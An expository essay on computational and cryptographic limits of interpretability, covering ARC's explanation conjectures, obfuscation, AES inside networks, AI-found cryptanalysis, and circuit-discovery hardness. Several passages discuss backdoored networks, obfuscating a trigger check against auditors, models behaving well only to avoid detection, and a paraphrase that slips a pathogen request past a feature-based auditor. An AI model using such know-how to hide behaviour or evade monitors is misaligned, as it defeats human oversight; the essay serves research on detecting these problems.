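Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As stated, this property is not rare enough among random networks. There are 2^n such inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^-n, so a random network has one violation on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no violations, and a verifier that must accept all of these networks cannot reject 99% of random networks. Changing "every output" to "every one of the first n/2 outputs"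 would repair the statement. At n = 20, a random network would then have 2^20/2^10 = 1,024 violations on average.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think that if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models. The conclusion about AI models is uncertain, because the conjecture could fail only on circuits so contrived that training never produces them.

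### Matching the accuracy of random sampling

The conjecture's verifier only outputs yes or no, but the practical aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if that is too rare to show up in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces a second hypothesis for this purpose, the matching sampling principle.

Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if three warning signs are all present. If each occurs once in a million inputs, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the detector outputs 1 with probability 10^-18. Three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three individual rates, while observing the combination directly would take about 10^18.

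In general, let M be a network architecture with weights θ, and let its input have two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The goal is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over random x. The principle is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
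- The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output. This is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- G is "mechanistic".

The context prevents a form of cheating. Without it, π could simply contain the right answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means that G's estimates must never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose we expect a network's average output to be 0 because of its structure, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs that G tries. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, because it would revise the estimate only for those hundred inputs. To improve on that estimate, it would need an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

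An explanation provides information that a naive calculation leaves out. For example, if the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) has random input bits, each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as independent gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, and the explanation is that the brackets share x₂.

Some facts have no explanation beyond calculation. Suppose a function of 100 bits depends on only 10 of them. π can list those 10, but if the function outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible settings by chance, G has to find that percentage by trying every setting.

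A pseudorandom function is no obstacle in itself, because G can estimate the function's average as 1/2 without looking at anything. The difficult case is a network that looks random but whose average differs from 1/2 for a hidden reason.

### An explainer that watches training

An explanation is of little use for checking a model if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second form of the principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights, there should be an algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation, taking at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator's accuracy then only has to match sampling on average over seeds and contexts.

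This version can still be true when the finished weights are cryptographically hard to interpret. Suppose T generates a 128-bit key from its seed, builds a network around it and obfuscates the result. There may be no efficient algorithm that recovers the key from the weights. But E has the seed, so it can generate the same key and include it in the explanation. The same goes for the original key of the backdoored circuit that Christiano and colleagues constructed.

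*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate a model's weights. This is the main reason the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to monitor training, hoping to record each new piece of structure as it forms.

An explainer of this kind can also output facts that nobody could check from the weights. Suppose T tries many random settings and keeps the one with the most unusual average, which is high purely by luck. E can record that this happened, but it has no short, checkable argument for the high average, so G has to rely on E's report. ARC accepts this because the principle already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over seeds, whether or not G can check the explanation. The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, must reject every false explanation for 99%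 of random circuits.

The principle is easier to satisfy than it may seem, because the order of its requirements allows a different E for each T. If the code of T already contains an obfuscated network, some E contains the original. But a developer who downloads such a network and fine-tunes it has no obvious way to write that E. The plan works best when the explainer has access to training from the start, and ARC's critics have pointed out that developers may prefer to keep building on an old base model.

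### Estimates for wide random networks

The clearest result so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concerns untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of a random ReLU network on Gaussian inputs without running the network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers.

A single ReLU shows why this can be worthwhile. If its input is a standard Gaussian number, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π). Estimating that average to within about 0.001 would take roughly 340,000 random samples. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers are only approximately Gaussian, so ARC's algorithm also tracks cumulants, which are statistics such as means, variances and correlations among several units. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and can include more of them when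 given more computation.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The new algorithm takes only about n/ε² for small enough ε, a factor of n less. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. However, they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware.

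The advantage was larger for rare events. Sampling N inputs is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With the same amount of arithmetic as sampling, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%.

These estimates do not yet carry over to trained networks. The algorithm starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the simplest deviations from them, which is reasonable when the weights are random. Training can make a few specific, complicated deviations matter far more, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. Even for random networks, ARC has not yet matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

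The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to treat trained weights as a typical draw from some more structured distribution, whose description would serve as the advice. But ARC notes that if a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, the useful structure may be in the function's output, and compressing the weights themselves would miss it.

The Alignment Research Center writes that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in identifying structure and using it as advice. It expects good toy examples to be a major step forward, and would consider continued failure a "huge red flag".

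### Objections to the search for explanations

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he doubted the plan, and later set out those doubts. Some of them are about whether explanations exist. ARC informally tested its principle on famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a simple heuristic argument. An exception was the Hadamard conjecture, that for every size divisible by 4 there is a square matrix of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC found no simple reason why.

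Matolcsi's larger worry was that there seemed to be no principled way to decide which facts about a language model an explanation should cover and which it may accept as brute facts. When a model follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in history, and the model has only learned that the words go together. An explanation has to accept this pairing as a brute fact. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

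A related problem is how to allocate limited compute. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception. Explanations would also have to cover the outside tools that a model uses, such as a Python interpreter or the internet. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, while colleagues at ARC usually said 10–20%.

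One ARC researcher replied that the best case for the work was a general framework for heuristic arguments about neural networks, which would probably be useful for something even if the larger plan failed. The researcher later conceded that any realistic application would have to deal with facts learned from data.

In 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just returned to ARC as executive director, gave a more confident reply. ARC no longer treats any fact about a purely computational system as brute. For example, if a chess program wins far less often after losing its queen, an explanation of the program and its opponent should predict the size of the drop more accurately than playing out a set of games would. ARC accepts only facts about the outside world as brute, and it prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as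 complicated as the model itself.

Christiano also thinks the budget problem has mostly gone away. The explanation now covers what the model has learned as a whole, and the estimator computes unstructured details if time allows. Choosing which facts about the data to learn remains a problem, but he expects it to be manageable. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

The reply makes ARC's goal clearer and, by Christiano's own account, bolder, but it is a plan, not a result. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) separates the two questions that the obfuscation example raised. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network at less than even, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Responding to a reader's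 comment, he added that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

### Explanations that people can understand

ARC's explanations are meant for algorithms to use, so they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, which requires a further assumption.

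Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, this is true of most of the important behaviour. The principle fails if models rely heavily on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

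Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form of the principle, but they offer no argument that the principle is true. They restrict it to systems within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave the definition of that class to future work, so nobody can yet prove or refute it.

They also want an explanation to predict the right outputs through intermediate steps that match the activations inside the network. The original circuit would fail this test as an explanation of an obfuscated network, because it computes the same outputs by different steps. To explain the activations, someone would also need to know how the obfuscator transformed the circuit.

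Explanatory optimism concerns whether a network's behaviour has an explanation people can understand, while the cryptographic limits concern whether anyone can find it. People designed AES and can understand it, but they may be unable to discover from an obfuscated network's weights that it runs AES. For a language model, ARC's methods might one day produce an explanation with a trillion parameters that predicts the model's behaviour accurately but that people can't follow.

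## From asymptotic theorems to networks of a fixed size

Most of the hardness results so far are asymptotic, meaning they concern polynomial-time algorithms on problems whose size grows without limit. A trained network has a fixed number of weights, so strictly speaking these results imply nothing about any single network. Even trying all 2^128 keys of AES-128 counts as constant time, because the number of steps is fixed. For any one network, there is even an algorithm that has the right explanation written into its code and prints it instantly. A hardness result for a network of a given size has to state in actual numbers how much computation is needed to explain it.

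### Concrete security

A concrete security claim has the form "no algorithm that takes t steps and makes q queries has an advantage above ε". For AES-128, two simple attacks suggest what ε should be. Guessing keys gives an advantage of about t/2^128. AES with a fixed key never maps two different blocks to the same output, but a random function eventually does, so checking for repeated outputs gives an advantage of about q²/2^129. With t = 2^80 and q = 2^32, the total is about 2^-48. Nobody has proved that no better attack exists, so this bound is a conjecture based on decades of failed attempts to find one.

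If a query-only tool could predict one output bit of an AES network on an untried input with 55% accuracy, within the same limits, the distinguisher described earlier would turn this into an advantage of 0.05, more than ten trillion times the conjectured maximum. So if AES is as strong as people think, no tool that can only query this particular network can predict it that accurately within those limits.

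This conversion loses almost nothing, but other proofs lose a lot. In the natural proofs example with 20 input bits, an advantage of 1/2 against the function became 2^-21 against the generator. Proofs for indistinguishability obfuscation usually lose a factor of about 2^n for circuits with n input bits. If n = 128, solving the underlying problems must take much more than 2^128 steps before the proof guarantees anything.

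An asymptotic result can also change without any practical effect. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that solving Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that this algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer will ever run the algorithm on an input where it helps.

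### Room for a cipher

A network needs surprisingly little space to run AES. In *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues list an AES-128 circuit with 36,663 gates (6,400 AND, 28,176 XOR and 2,087 NOT). The circuit takes both the key and the message as inputs. All its AND gates are in the S-boxes, each of which uses 32 of them to replace one byte with another. The circuit therefore has 200 S-boxes, 160 for the ten rounds of encryption and 40 for deriving a separate key for each round.

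A network with a fixed key can store the round keys, so it doesn't need those 40. *A More Compact AES, and More* (Osvik and Canright, 2024) reduces the encryption itself to 1,338 bit operations per byte, or 21,408 for a 16-byte block. Of these, 1,408 XOR a bit with a round-key bit. Because the key is fixed, each of these XORs either does nothing or always flips the bit, and nearby weights can absorb the flip, which leaves 20,000 gates.

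An XOR gate takes two ReLUs and an AND or OR gate takes one, so the logic requires at most 40,000 neurons. However, this circuit is about 300 gates deep, far deeper than most language models, and a layered network would need extra neurons to carry values forward.

A wider design needs far fewer layers. Shamir builds each S-box from neurons that respond to exactly one of its 256 possible inputs, using 1,024 neurons in a single layer. That is 128 for each of the eight output bits, but the output bits can share neurons, so 256 are enough. A round has 16 S-boxes and therefore needs 4,096 neurons. The mixing step that follows computes 128 parities of at most seven bits each, which takes at most 1,024 neurons in a second layer. The last round has no mixing step. The total is

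10 × 4,096 + 9 × 1,024 = 50,176 neurons in 19 layers.

Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward units each, or about 459,000 in total. AES would need about 11% as many units, though this compares only size, because Mistral's units are not ReLUs. If each layer passes plain bits to the next, AES needs fewer than 700,000 nonzero weights, about one for every 10,000 weights in the model. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more.

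Researchers have already built AES into a language model. Weng, Weng and Li (2026), in *A Built-in Crypto Expert for Artificial Intelligence*, used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. They made one subnetwork a smooth imitation of AES that gradients can pass through, and the model learned to send it sensitive tokens for encryption. After training, they replaced the imitation with ordinary AES.

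So networks are large enough to implement ciphers, and something other than size keeps ciphers out of trained ones. According to Shamir, people have repeatedly tried to train networks on pairs of AES inputs and outputs, and every attempt has failed.

### The price of hiding it

The key of this 50,176-neuron network is readable from its weights. Hiding it with a proven guarantee requires obfuscation, which takes far more resources. A model with a trillion weights could use 50 million of them for each of the 20,000 gates in AES. In 2014, Apon, Huang, Katz and Malozemoff built the first implementation of a general-purpose obfuscator, which needed hours of computation and tens of gigabytes for a function with fewer than 20 gates. Even if the memory needed grew only in proportion to the number of gates, AES would need tens of terabytes, while a trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes. Later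 attacks also broke the encoding scheme that the implementation relied on.

Later constructions have better security foundations, but no one appears to have published measurements of any of them on a circuit as large as AES. Obfuscation is clearly far from practical use, but without such measurements it is uncertain how far.

Obfuscating a whole language model would be much harder still. In the list by Archer and colleagues, a single 64-bit floating-point multiplication takes 44,899 gates, more than their entire AES circuit. Models can use much less precise numbers, but even at 100 gates per multiplication, a model with seven billion weights would need about 700 billion gates to process one token, 35 million times as many as AES needs.

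An attacker would therefore do better to obfuscate only a small part of the network, such as the check for a trigger. That part would still be a huge block of weights with no visible pattern, and an auditor might well notice it without being able to interpret it. The theorem by Christiano and colleagues does not prevent this, because it compares two obfuscated circuits and does not cover whether an auditor can detect obfuscation.

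### Cryptanalysis by AI in 2026

All of these figures depend on the best known attacks, and AI systems started finding new attacks in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a shortened version of AES.

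The cryptographer Matthew Green assessed both in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). The HAWK attack still takes exponential time, so little has changed asymptotically, but it roughly halves the number of bits of security. If breaking a scheme used to take 2^128 steps, halving the exponent would leave 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Doubling the key size would restore the security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main selling point.

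The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds. It takes 2^89 cipher operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choice, so it is far from practical. Green considers it a modest improvement on work from 2013. Attacks get much harder with each extra round. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier attacks take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^99 for seven.

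Their benchmark has 191 tasks, most of them from past competitions to choose cryptographic standards. Five models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Two models independently found an attack that recovers the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, and Fluri and colleagues believe this attack was previously unknown.

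Many of these schemes had received little attention because they dropped out of their competitions early. An improvised cipher or obfuscation method inside a network would have had even less testing, so AI systems that break obscure ciphers might also become good at interpreting such networks. The current results are much less of a concern for a designer who uses full AES for its ordinary purpose.

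In November, Anthropic released results on lattice problems, which underlie most of the new post-quantum standards. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes cryptography more efficient. When the number of components is fixed and each has size n, the algorithm runs in n^O(log n) steps, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential.

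The standard ML-KEM uses n = 256. If we set the hidden constant in the exponent to 1, the formula gives 256^8 = 2^64 steps. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, says the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations on even the smallest version of ML-KEM. The standard also gains security by adding components while n stays at 256, so the speedup for large n doesn't apply to it directly. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now.

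CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will need fewer computing resources at practical sizes. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind those systems.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Their advice to move to those standards faster suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, which rely on factoring and discrete logarithms, but they did not confirm this. They also gave no running times, so outsiders cannot tell whether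 the weaknesses affect the asymptotic assumptions or only particular key sizes.

### Which attacks would matter

A practical attack on AES would remove the limit on query-only tools for networks that run AES. A designer could switch to another cipher, and the natural proofs theorem would still hold because it needs only some generator with subexponential security. To undo the general results, someone would have to show that one-way functions do not exist, or at least that none is hard enough.

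The more specific results are more exposed:

| Result | What it relies on | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only tools cannot predict a network running AES | AES | A practical attack on all ten rounds |
| No natural property against general circuits | Some generator with hardness 2^(k^δ) | Faster attacks on every possible generator |
| The same for constant-depth networks, using Naor–Reingold functions | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | A fast algorithm for discrete logarithms |
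| No efficient defence against backdoors in general circuits | Obfuscation and one-way functions | Attacks on every possible obfuscator |
| Nobody can efficiently find close pairs in a network with a random first layer | Worst-case lattice problems | A fast algorithm for general lattices |

A fast algorithm for general lattices would also undo the learning results that assume learning with errors or learning with rounding is hard. Anthropic's quantum algorithm does not undo them, because it exploits a structure that general lattices lack. The random first layer also lacks this structure, since its entries are independent.

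Quantum computers large enough to calculate discrete logarithms would break the Naor–Reingold functions and the best-founded obfuscator, but constructions based on other assumptions could preserve the barriers.

The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does limited damage. CIRG mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation, but describes them as only slightly subexponential. An attack that took 2^(k/log k) steps, for instance, would be subexponential, but the natural proofs theorem would still hold because δ can be an arbitrarily small positive constant.

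Green thinks symmetric ciphers such as AES are more robust than public-key cryptography. Designers can make symmetric ciphers as messy as they like, while public-key schemes need a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut, and people know only a handful of these. He mentions that we might live in "Minicrypt", the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography.

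In that world, pseudorandom functions would still exist, and query-only tools still could not predict them. Indistinguishability obfuscation would not exist, because it and one-way functions together are enough to build public-key encryption. The main assumption of the theorem about undetectable backdoors would then be false. The limits on tools without the weights therefore rest on a safer assumption than the limits on tools that have them.

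If one-way functions did not exist, neither would pseudorandom functions, and every barrier that depends on them would disappear. Most cryptography would also become insecure, including digital signatures and the encryption of long messages with short keys. The one-time pad would still be secure, but it needs a secret key as long as everything it encrypts.

Even then, interpretability would not necessarily become easy. P could still differ from NP, and then certifying that a behaviour never occurs would remain hard in the worst case.

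## Which interpretability claims survive

These barriers rule out some claims about what an interpretability tool can do, leave others conditional, and have no bearing on the rest.

### Five kinds of promise

Under standard assumptions, no efficient tool can use the weights alone to answer many questions correctly for every possible network. If P differs from NP, no efficient tool can always tell whether a network ever shows a given behaviour. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, polynomial-size networks are not efficiently defendable, so no efficient tool can always recognise a planted trigger. Sampling can still answer easier questions, such as how often a network outputs 1.

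**A guarantee for networks from a stated training process** survives conditionally. No theorem here excludes it for ordinary training, but nobody has proved one for language models. Anyone claiming it would have to describe the process in detail, including the initial weights, because gradient descent from a specially designed starting point can run any efficient learning program, and a frozen random first layer can create pairs of inputs that no efficient tool finds. ARC's "train and explain" principle is a conjecture of this type, in which the explainer also gets the training seed.

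**A checked explanation of one network** survives, because the hardness results limit how reliably a tool can find explanations across many networks, not whether someone can check one after finding it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network runs AES-128 and extracts a key from its weights. If the key correctly predicts three 128-bit outputs on fresh inputs, the match is not plausibly luck. Proving that the network runs AES on every input would be harder, and for some networks it could be infeasible.

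The claim that **a probe works on average on known behaviours** also survives. If a probe is right on 960 of 1,000 fresh labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives more than 99% confidence that its true accuracy is above 91%, whatever the network computes internally. This bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test examples, and only to behaviour that somebody knows how to label.

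Whether we can certify that a rare behaviour is absent depends on what "absent" means. If it means "rarer than one in a million on this distribution", three million random inputs from that distribution without an example give 95% confidence. If it means "on no input at all", queries alone cannot establish it. Even with access to the weights, no efficient method works for every network if P ≠ NP. If NP also differs from coNP, some networks lack the behaviour but have no short proof of its absence. Certifying a particular network depends on someone finding a proof.

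### Finding circuits is hard without any cryptography

Circuit discovery is hard in the worst case even when nothing has been hidden in the network. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that a basic version of the problem is NP-hard. The task is to decide, given a ReLU network, an input and a number u, whether some set of at most u neurons produces the same output on that input without the rest of the network.

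One of their proofs turns a graph into a network. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points is NP-complete. The network has one neuron for each point and one for each connection, plus an input and an output. A connection's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its points do, and the output fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 connection neurons do. For k = 10, that is 45 connections, which ten points have only if they are all connected. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of ten.

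Searching only for small circuits is still hard. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10^33 sets of ten neurons, and under a standard conjecture the exponent in the running time has to grow with the size of the circuit. Unless P equals NP, no efficient tool can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

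*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many other questions, some of which are easy.

| What the tool has to find | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond strongly to every input in one list and to none in another | Polynomial time |
| A set of neurons that reproduces the output on one input, and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |
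| A set of at most u neurons that reproduces the output on one input | NP-complete |
| A set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Whether the output on one input survives the removal of any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete, but fast if the group is small |
| The number of sufficient circuits for one input | #P-complete (as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula) |
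| A set of at most u neurons that reproduces the output on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |

The second row is the tractable version of circuit discovery. A tool can put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The output is right with none removed, and we can assume it is wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron makes it wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a network with a million neurons. The remaining neurons may include many that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods such as ACDC get interesting results partly because they are well suited to this easier problem.

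The last row is harder because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on every input, whereas checking it on one input takes a single run. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain why circuits that match a network on a test set often fail on other inputs.

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved a stronger kind of hardness, PSPACE-hardness, for finding the neurons that a behaviour requires. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. But their proof works by showing that even simulating the circuit is PSPACE-hard. One pass through a feedforward network takes only polynomial time, so this result is about circuits with feedback loops.

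All of these results concern the worst case, and the hard networks in the proofs encode deliberately chosen graphs. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that fail on only a "small number" of cases, but "small" here means polynomially many failures among exponentially many networks of a given size. A tool that was right on 99% of networks would not contradict that theorem. Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete, yet in practice modern solvers handle many large instances. The NP-complete problems in the table can be translated into satisfiability problems and given to the same solvers.

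Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with each other or return unfaithful circuits. This evidence seems ambiguous, because methods would also disagree if a network had several redundant mechanisms for the same behaviour, even if each mechanism were easy to find.

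### Circuits that come with a proof

The usual way to test a circuit is to run it on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the full network's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. The method puts the network and the candidate circuit side by side and gives both the same input. A verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, must then show that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. The region contains every image within a small distance of the chosen ones. The search starts from the whole network and checks its components one by one, removing each only if the proof still succeeds without it.

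On four small image networks, every circuit found with the verifier held over the whole region, but most circuits found by the same search using samples did not.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.31 s and 612 s |
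| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, so the drawback is almost entirely the extra computing time. These tests fixed the components outside the circuit at zero. Hadad and colleagues also ran a test that let those components take any values they could have on inputs in the region. The usual methods for finding circuits fix the outside components at zero or at their average, and between 33% and 63% of the circuits they found passed this second test, depending on the network and method.

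Proving that a circuit is faithful doesn't prove that it is the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs the XOR of six components, whose values are x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The repeated values cancel, so the output is x₂. The first three components alone also give x₂, and removing the second and third together leaves the first, which still gives x₂. But removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at three.

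They prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and give conditions under which their combined guarantees have that property. In that case the search ends at a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, though a smaller circuit made of different components may exist. To look for a smaller circuit, they collect "blocking sets", groups of components from which every faithful circuit includes at least one member. The size of the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs the search had already found a circuit of this size, which proves that no faithful circuit is smaller. Finding the smallest circuit is hard in the worst case, but it was feasible for these networks.

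The guarantees cover neighbourhoods of particular images, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Another approach is to prove how well a network performs overall, using an explanation of its mechanism to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The mechanism is a single attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. For example, 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as 58.

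Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences proves its exact accuracy but takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three different numbers. It takes about 2^25 operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The shortest proofs use everything the researchers knew about the mechanism and take about 2^21 operations, but the best of them proves a lower bound of only 70.2%.

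These programs return a valid lower bound for any network of this shape, trained or not, but the bound may be useless, as it presumably would be for a network with random weights. A tool can therefore be sound on every network without contradicting the hardness results, as long as it is allowed to return weak answers on the hard ones.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation leaves out small parts of the computation, and the bound has to cover the case where these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 parts each contribute an error of 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the errors are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1, but without any information about how they combine, the bound has to be 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger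 than the actual error, which made it too loose to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

For this reason, the Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. Its own analysis of the same network roughly follows the 95.3% proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the result is much closer to the true accuracy. However, an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone points out more structure.

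ARC also suggests a way to grade explanations that are not proofs, by counting the bits of surprise that remain. Its example is a circuit with eight input bits that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the agreement of all 256 outputs counts as 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit to state. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, the total of explanation and remaining surprise falls to about 107 bits. A full explanation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, which takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

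Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous error times the most that the layer can stretch a distance, plus a new error from describing the layer by its features. Stretching alone can make the bound useless. If each of ten layers could double a distance, the bound on an error made before them would grow by a factor of 1,024.

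Part of the new error arises because features interact inside a neuron, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, adding a penalty on these interactions. In one layer, they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. This preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The resulting bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

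### Features that change under paraphrase

People interpret parts of a model by reading the features of a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations, or a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether those features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They used five small open-weight language models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. Their score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share 10 of their 20 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

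Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the score, averaged over layers, to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.54. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder had the lowest score, 0.13, which means that only four or five of the 20 features were the same. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", but a paraphrase activates features for workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would block the original request and allow the paraphrase.

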